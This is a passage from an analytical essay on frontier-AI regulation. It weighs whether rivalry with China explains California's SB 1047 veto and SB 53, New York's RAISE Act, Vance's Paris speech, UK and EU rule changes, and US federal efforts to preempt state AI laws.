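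Wiener also complained that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki. This is mostly accurate, although Kwon did object to California's attorney general and a state board enforcing the safety protocols, but not to the protocols themselves. He predicted that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" but did not estimate how long it would delay a new model. The case for light rules depends on whether that delay would be a week or a year.

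### Newsom's veto message

The bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave four reasons:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
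2. It risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".
3. It ignored how people used a model. A large system had to meet strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
4. It did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Newsom did not mention China or any other foreign competitor in his message vetoing SB 1047. The only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". He began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and when he wrote that "we" lead in AI, he meant Californians.

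Newsom used the phrase "national security" twice in his veto message, neither time as an objection to the bill. He used it once to describe the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing. In the other passage, he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the "national security implications of this technology" and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. So although he vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, he rejected the company's main argument against it.

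Newsom's reasoning was much closer to that of Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat whose letter to Wiener is on the House Science Committee's website (2024). Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", and that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks while neglecting known ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also worried about the bill's effects on open-source developers and California's economy. She mentioned American competitiveness once, in connection with open-source models, and did not mention China. Lofgren supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words about the federal institute. Both may have taken the phrase from another source, but the resemblance suggests that objections about science and evidence influenced his veto message more than Khosla's argument about a clash of values.

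### Doubts about the stated reasons

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's veto message. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Newsom would have signed a bill that covered small models too, and answered "Of course not". Newsom had earlier warned that SB 1047 might have a "chilling effect". Mowshowitz suggested that Newsom was really worried about the industry, had given in to lobbying, or was considering a run for president. Senator Scott Wiener was more restrained, remarking in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to change the text.

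There is substantial evidence of lobbying against SB 1047. According to Lovely's article *Lies and deception*, Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and made false claims about the bill. For example, the firm said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used to cause harm, when the text at the time required only "reasonable assurance". The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account comes partly from anonymous supporters of the bill, points to the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress also asked for a veto, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill.

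These accounts come from the losing side, and Newsom may have agreed with donors rather than obeyed them. But his critics had good reason to look for hidden motives, and they suggested only commercial and electoral ones, none involving China.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that academic experts would help the state design better rules. Their working group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described the rewritten bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

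| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Published, and subject to a duty of reasonable care | Published, with no set standard for its content |
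| Unreasonably risky model | No release | No ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. For a first serious violation involving a model with $500 million of training compute, the maximum penalty is $1 million;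 under SB 1047 it would have been $50 million.

Legislators added many of these limits late, among changes that the committee said were made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which an earlier version had required from 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and barred cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. Nearly all of these changes reduce a company's costs, its liability or the number of companies affected. An exemption for lawful federal government activity has the clearest connection to national security.

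### Why SB 53 became law

OpenAI emphasized China more in 2025 than it had in 2024. Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to him about California's plans for AI rules, without naming the bill. Lehane (2025) argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law notorious for delaying construction.

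But Lehane asked only that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which Lehane said "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". This undercut his warning about the Space Race, because if OpenAI was about to accept similar requirements in Europe, California's could not slow it down much. His stronger point was that inconsistent rules can slow a company down even when each set is reasonable.

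The other opponents were also fewer or less firm than in 2024. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would write into law the testing and safety promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. A company that keeps such promises benefits when the law also binds its less careful competitors.

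In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who worked on SB 53, questioned whether the race with China was relevant to some of the companies that invoked it. He said that Meta, a leading opponent of state AI laws, was building endless feeds of AI-generated video, and he doubted that national security required the United States to beat China at that. His objection is fair for video feeds but weaker for frontier models in general, because the model that generates a video may share its methods and hardware with models that have military uses.

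Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He said the law balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive. Signing it casts doubt on the first reason he had given for vetoing SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not cover small, specialized models, and it places most of its duties on even fewer companies. Its requirements depend no more than SB 1047's did on whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. If these faults had been decisive in 2024, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 as well. His objection about evidence is easier to reconcile with signing SB 53, because he now had a report from experts he had chosen. So is his worry about innovation, since SB 53 requires much less of developers.

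### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier-AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The original version was closer to SB 1047, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. While the bill awaited a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul, a political group called Leading the Future, funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, attacked it and its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores. The group's leaders said such laws would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. They also accused New York of adding to a patchwork of state laws, again combining the argument about China with one about federal authority.

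Hochul signed the act in December 2025, despite a federal campaign to override such laws, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. They enacted the amendments in early 2026. The amended act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

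New York weakened its bill and passed it during a few months of intense talk about China. Fear of China may have contributed to the changes, but SB 53 is a more obvious model for them. The revenue threshold and the $1 million penalty match SB 53's, and Hochul presented the act as building on California's law. Matching another state's rules also addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which companies would have made whether or not China had an AI industry.

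### How much the rivalry explains

Newsom did not cite rivalry with China as a reason for the veto, and he had little reason to hide it if it was one. OpenAI, prominent investors and national trade groups had already made the argument about China in public, and a governor with national ambitions could have repeated it without hurting himself politically. It would also have been easier to defend than his complaint about small models. He had just insisted that California could regulate AI's implications for national security, which makes it less likely that he left China out because he thought foreign competition was not a governor's business.

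The timing doesn't support rivalry as an explanation for the veto either. Between September 2024 and September 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, measures of the American lead shrank, and OpenAI gave China more prominence in its letters to California. If fear of China had governed Newsom's decisions on frontier AI, he should have been more reluctant to sign a bill in 2025, but he signed SB 53. However, Wiener and the legislature had weakened that bill before it reached him, so his signature shows only that a more intense rivalry didn't stop him from accepting a light law. He might still have vetoed SB 1047 in 2025, possibly with China in mind.

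Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even without national-security competition. None of the reasons in his veto message depended on it. Investors would still have disliked the liability, open-source developers would still have feared the shutdown rule, and companies could still have threatened to leave. California was generally willing to regulate technology. It had already passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality, and Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto. SB 1047 was different because it would have placed costly duties and large potential penalties on some of the state's most valuable companies while they were still building their models.

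Rivalry with China could have had an indirect effect by making companies and members of Congress oppose the bill more strongly than they otherwise would have. This is possible in Khosla's case but less likely in Lofgren's, since she did not mention China. Andreessen Horowitz had nearly 100 AI investments to protect regardless of the rivalry.

California's economic interest and the lobbying together best explain the veto. They are difficult to separate because the lobbyists' main message to Newsom was that the bill would damage California's economy. He may have believed them, owed some of them favours, or both. The legislature heard the same warnings and still passed the bill comfortably, but opponents had to persuade many legislators to defeat it there and only Newsom to get it vetoed. Public support was not enough to prevent the veto. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured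 SB 1047 by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

The design of the bills helps explain why Newsom signed SB 53 more than why he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases and largest penalties, so the companies had less to oppose. The working group also gave Newsom a way to sign a frontier-AI law without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. Lobbying still narrowed the bill in 2025, but did not kill it.

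If rivalry with China affected SB 53, it most likely did so through the late amendments. Legislators made them less than a month after Lehane's letter, and some may have had China in mind. But the changes match the companies' complaints about cost and liability, and Lehane did not get the broad exemption he had asked for. The audit requirement had also faced a practical problem from the start. The AI auditing industry was still too young to meet the demand, so the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had delayed the requirement until 2030 in an earlier version of the bill.

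## Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025

On February 11, 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Vice President JD Vance argued against strict AI rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit followed two on AI safety, in Britain and South Korea. Vance did not quite make the race argument, although DeepSeek's release of its R1 model three weeks earlier had made the speech an obvious occasion for it.

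### Four priorities and the case against regulation

Vance announced that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he then listed four priorities for the Trump administration:

1. American AI should remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States should be other countries' partner of choice.
2. Governments should avoid "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
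3. AI should be free from ideological bias, and American AI should never become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
4. AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, not replace them.

Most of his reasons for the second priority were economic. Restricting AI now, he argued, would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and deter innovators from taking necessary risks. He attributed America's huge investment in research to its "open regulatory environment", and expected the United States to attract over half of the roughly $700 billion he said investors would spend on AI in 2028. He said the administration's AI action plan, then in draft, would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Bradford's work suggests that deep capital markets and open immigration deserve much of the credit Vance gave to light rules.

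He also argued that regulation protects large companies from small ones. He said the people demanding the most aggressive rules were very often those with "an incumbent advantage", so governments should ask whom a proposed safety rule would benefit. This suspicion is consistent with the Senate hearing of May 2023, where OpenAI and IBM asked for heavier regulation. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047, even though the bill covered only the most expensive models.

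Vance also complained about European law. He said that the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police harmful and illegal content, burdened American companies and restricted free speech. In his view, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, imposed "endless legal compliance costs" on smaller firms, some of which blocked European users. He added that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

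### Authoritarian regimes and stolen technology

Vance turned to foreign adversaries about ten minutes into his 15-and-a-half-minute speech, while discussing his third priority. After mocking image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, he said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, monitor users and censor speech. He added that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military and surveillance capabilities, capture foreign data and spread propaganda.

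Vance proposed to deal with authoritarian regimes through security controls. The administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with allies to extend those protections, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". He also warned other governments against buying subsidized technology from these regimes, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. A country that did so, he said, would be "chaining" itself to "an authoritarian master" that wanted to seize its information infrastructure.

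### Whether Vance made the race argument

Vance never said that rules had to be light because a rival might overtake the United States. He came closest when he said that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", since winning implies a competitor, but he then said that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. Earlier he had said that the United States led in AI and that his administration "plans to keep it that way", again referring to computing power and American-made chips.

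Listeners who already accepted the race argument could easily infer that competition with China was a reason for light rules, and the coverage made that inference easier. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* noted that Vance did not mention China or DeepSeek, but reported that a race between global powers had overshadowed the summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described his remarks on authoritarian regimes as "hinting at China", which is surely right. Neither account claims that he gave China as a reason for light rules. Some admirers did not mention the rivalry at all, including the R Street Institute, whose *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution.

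Vance therefore recommended the policies that the race argument supports, few duties for developers and tight controls against adversaries, but he defended them separately. His silence about China is weak evidence of his motives, because a Chinese vice premier was attending the summit and Europeans have little reason to loosen their own laws so that America can stay ahead. But the speech shows that the administration had a full case against AI regulation that did not depend on China.

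### Who signed the declaration

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that the signatories promised to widen access to AI, limit its environmental impact and make it "safe, secure and trustworthy". Their concrete commitments were small, such as a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs, and nothing in the declaration would have delayed a frontier model.

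China, France, India and the EU signed the summit's declaration. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, plus the EU and the African Union, and other counts run from 60 to 64. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Several other countries that had taken part in the earlier British-led safety talks also refused, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing the summit declaration. CSIS reported that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and RUSI described the diversity language as a widely suspected cause. These explanations fit the administration's domestic politics and are unrelated to fear of losing an AI race.

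Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The government was asking for more attention to security rather than fewer rules. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, Downing Street answered, "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

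### Britain's missing AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's legislative programme, Britain's new Labour government under Keir Starmer promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful AI models. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, reported the pledge that day. The government had not published a bill when Vance spoke seven months later.

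Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, feared that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump camp. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* also relayed a Guardian report, based on anonymous Labour sources, that this was the motive. Onwurah's inference was reasonable given the timing, but she was not one of the ministers who made the decision, and nobody can check what the anonymous sources knew. The delay may also have had other causes, since the pledge was vague from the start and ministers were in a separate dispute over AI and copyright.

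By 2026 the promise had disappeared. An AI bill was "conspicuously absent" from the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). The 37 planned bills included one that would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister later that year, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) responded that the copyright claim overstated the law, since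 copyright holders can sue a developer but training a model is not forbidden. Narayan's argument also did not address the main problem, which is that the models Britons use come from abroad.

The government then moved towards regulation by another route. On October 12, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and water supplies, to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) described in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* a clause giving the government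 broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Fear of foreign threats can make this kind of law easier to pass. Such a law is closer to a security control than to the duties on developers that Labour promised in 2024.

In November, a cross-party Commons committee concluded that this was not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the absence of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a dangerous release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many new models before release, but only with their developers' consent. The committee wanted Parliament to give the government a legal right to access.

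Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected that approach on December 6, 2026, saying that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might then lose access to frontier models. He also said that much of the race was about great-power competition between the United States and China, and that rules were useless with "no one to regulate". Constantin (2026) added in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that officials feared the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

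Reynolds's reason for light rules differs from Cruz's and Khosla's. He worried about dependence on American companies, not about China overtaking Britain, which has no lead to protect. That worry could exist without China, since companies sometimes withhold products from places with burdensome rules, as Vance had pointed out in the case of GDPR. But rivalry between the US and China may make the problem worse. Narayan said ministers had worked with the American government as well as the laboratories to keep the institute's access, and a government that treats its best models as strategic assets is likely to be stricter about sharing them.

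The threat may also be exaggerated. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, much as Wiener had argued that SB 1047 would apply to anyone serving Californians. Britain's economy is not much smaller than California's, so leaving it would be expensive for companies. However, the leading companies also had their headquarters in California, which gave its legislators much more bargaining power than British ministers have. People who worry about security also need not share Reynolds's position. In the same week, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm.

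### The EU's Digital Omnibus

When Vance spoke, the EU already had an AI law that could be weakened. The AI Act, published in July 2024, bans some uses of AI, places strict requirements on "high-risk" ones and sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. On May 29, 2026, the Council and the Parliament amended it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026. The amendment, now law, mainly changes the timetable.

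| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| National schemes for supervised testing | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| New bans added by the Omnibus | None | December 2026 |

The delay had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to comply with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026. Enforcing the rules on time would have meant penalizing companies that had no agreed way to comply.

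The Omnibus also simplified some duties for smaller organizations, but it made the Act stricter in one respect by adding restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the Omnibus delayed the law without fixing it. The Act will take full effect in August 2028 unless legislators change it again.

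### Competitiveness and American pressure

Supporters of the Omnibus spoke of "simplification", "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo connects this language to a report on the European economy by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Concern about competitiveness resembles the race argument but is a different reason for weakening rules. A government concerned with competitiveness wants investment, jobs and successful companies, so losing a start-up to California is as bad as losing one to Shenzhen, while a government in a security rivalry fears that another state will use AI to spy on it, coerce it or fight it. The United States is Europe's leading economic competitor in AI and also a military ally.

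European leaders at the Paris summit talked mainly about economic competition in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced plans to mobilize €200 billion of public and private investment. Emmanuel Macron promoted France's nuclear power as a way to attract data centres. DW reported that he also favoured cutting red tape, although he defended regulation as necessary for trust.

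Security rivalry is a weaker motive in the EU, yet legislators there still postponed some of the most demanding AI rules. This makes it more plausible that American politicians would have resisted strict rules even without competition from China. The comparison is imperfect, because some Europeans regard dependence on foreign technology as a security problem, and because the EU kept far more rules than the United States ever adopted. The EU also kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. This suggests that fear of losing a race to build frontier AI did not drive the Omnibus, since those rules should then have been the first to be postponed.

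American pressure may have contributed to the Omnibus, which followed within sixteen months of Vance's explicit warning in Paris. A few weeks before the speech, President Trump had called European fines on technology companies "a form of taxation". But Draghi published his report in September 2024, before Trump won the election, and Macron was already pressing for lighter regulation when Vance arrived. The missed deadlines for standards would also have caused problems regardless of who was the American president.

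The Omnibus also fits American demands poorly. Vance criticized two European laws by name, the Digital Services Act and GDPR, but not the AI Act. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, even though they fall heavily on American companies. Pressure from Washington probably made delay more attractive to politicians who already wanted it. But Vance's complaint was about the cost of European rules to American companies, which he would have had reason to resent even if China had no AI industry.

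## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the effort to stop state AI laws

The AI action plan that Vance promised in Paris was part of a wider effort to reduce AI regulation in the United States. The effort began with the repeal of a presidential order, but most of it concerned state laws, because Congress had imposed almost no duties on AI developers. Its supporters mentioned China at nearly every step, so this is where rivalry would be most likely to weaken domestic rules.

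### The repeal of Biden's order

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and had told federal agencies to develop guidance for many uses of AI. The repeal did not undo all of this at once. In a further order, Trump told three officials, including David Sacks, to review the agencies' work and get rid of anything that conflicted with the new policy, according to the law firm Skadden's *Broad Biden Order Is Withdrawn*.

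A week after the repeal, as alarm about DeepSeek's R1 model wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices, Sacks posted that R1 had proved Trump right. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quoted him as answering "(Obviously not.)" to whether China would have restrained its own companies in the same way. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China did have its own safety rules.

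R1 cannot have caused the repeal, because Trump had promised it during the campaign, as Grant noted in *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*. Rivalry with China may have influenced the promise, but R1 only gave Sacks a new way to defend the repeal. It was not a very good defence, because American companies had kept their lead through nearly 15 months under Biden's order. In OpenAI's submission to the White House that March, Lehane (2025) described R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models".

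### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded to a request for advice on the action plan. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that it benefited from American state laws, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. By OpenAI's count, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

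OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would let federal agencies test their models. In return, the companies would get intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, which the federal government would preempt, or override. Lehane's example of a rule to preempt was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

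The point about enforcement is fair, since California can fine OpenAI much more easily than DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. But the federal government would have the same difficulty, so this is an argument against binding rules at any level of government. OpenAI was also offering little in exchange. Most of the leading companies had volunteered for similar testing under Biden (Meyer, 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*), so the main new element was the protection from state law.

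Google also wanted preemption of state safety laws for frontier models, but its argument relied less on China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google warned that America's "lead is not assured" and wrote of a "global AI competition". It named China in a passage about patents, where it worried that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could block American companies. Google also complained about the "AI diffusion" rule, which Biden had introduced in January to stop China from obtaining American chips through third countries. It supported the rule's aims but said the burden on American cloud companies was disproportionate.

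Anthropic (2025) used China as a reason for the government to do more. The company had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its capacity to test American and foreign models. It wrote that if the evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them.

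Anthropic also wanted tighter limits on chip exports. It asked the administration to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China and which existing controls didn't cover. Under the diffusion rule, buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's more advanced H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic thought this made smuggling too easy. It also asked for better security at AI laboratories, because China could get around the export controls by stealing a frontier model trained on chips it wasn't allowed to buy.

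All three companies wrote about China as a rival in the same month, but Meyer lists only OpenAI and Google as asking for preemption. Something other than China must explain the difference, whether commercial interest or a different view of how dangerous AI is.

### The Action Plan

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The administration applied this to regulation in the first policy section, writing that "America's private sector must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the country's lead, according to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The section contains no estimate of how long any rule had delayed a model.

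The plan directed federal agencies to find regulations that hindered AI and repeal or revise them. This instruction relied on an executive order of January 31, 2025, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", which was not specific to AI. An administration that was cutting rules across the economy would probably have cut AI rules even if China had been far behind.

The plan threatened to limit federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules. Agencies with discretionary AI-related funding were to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The administration also promised to respect states' right to pass "prudent laws", but it defined neither "prudent" nor "burdensome". State legislators could not tell in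 advance which laws would cost their state money, and that uncertainty may have been part of the deterrent.

Alongside this, the plan added a long list of security controls:

- CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for back doors and censorship.
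- Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on promises.
- The Commerce Department would explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips, and would work with intelligence agencies to find countries where smugglers were diverting them.
- New export controls would cover components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves.
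- Security agencies would help AI companies protect their technology from hackers and disloyal employees.

The plan is good evidence that rivalry can weaken developers' duties while strengthening security controls. But few of the new controls would bind an American AI developer. Frontier models would be tested in partnership with their developers, and the duty to screen DNA orders falls on biology laboratories and their suppliers. The administration also cited rivals as the reason for testing American models, writing that the risks in those models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

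Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the testing, but argued that American leadership also depended on strict export controls and on standards for transparency in AI development. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line on global dominance made life harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this kind of reaction when one country announces a race.

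### The ten-year moratorium

The funding threat was a milder version of a proposal the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans planned to pass the bill in the Senate through a budget procedure that requires a simple majority instead of 60 votes but allows only provisions that directly affect the budget. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz therefore changed the ban into a condition that states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole also put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

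Supporters of the moratorium often cited competition with China and national security. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would give "a massive gift to communist China". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that regulation by 50 states had "national security implications". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the measure would let companies develop advanced technology for the military without interference from "anti-innovation politicians", according to The Sun Malaysia's *US Congress battle over state AI regulations heats up*.

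Supporters of the moratorium also had reasons unrelated to China. Cruz followed his warning about China with one about the "DEI speech police", meaning state laws that he thought would force progressive politics on AI models. The moratorium was also the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

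Much of the opposition came from Cruz's own party. Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the moratorium's firmest opponents. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop it. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) explained that many of their states had AI laws they wanted to keep. Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also objected, by Inside Privacy's count. Tennessee had a law against imitating artists' voices with AI, and Texas had just passed a broad AI law with protections for children.

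These opponents could accept that the United States was competing with China and still oppose the moratorium. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said he recognized "the risks of both overregulation at home and competition from China", but he thought the moratorium's definitions were too broad and endangered existing Tennessee laws. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the measure to free-trade agreements, which also put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people".

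Over the last weekend in June, Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. A law could still have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then withdrew from the compromise and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Early on July 1, the Senate passed that amendment 99 to 1 (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

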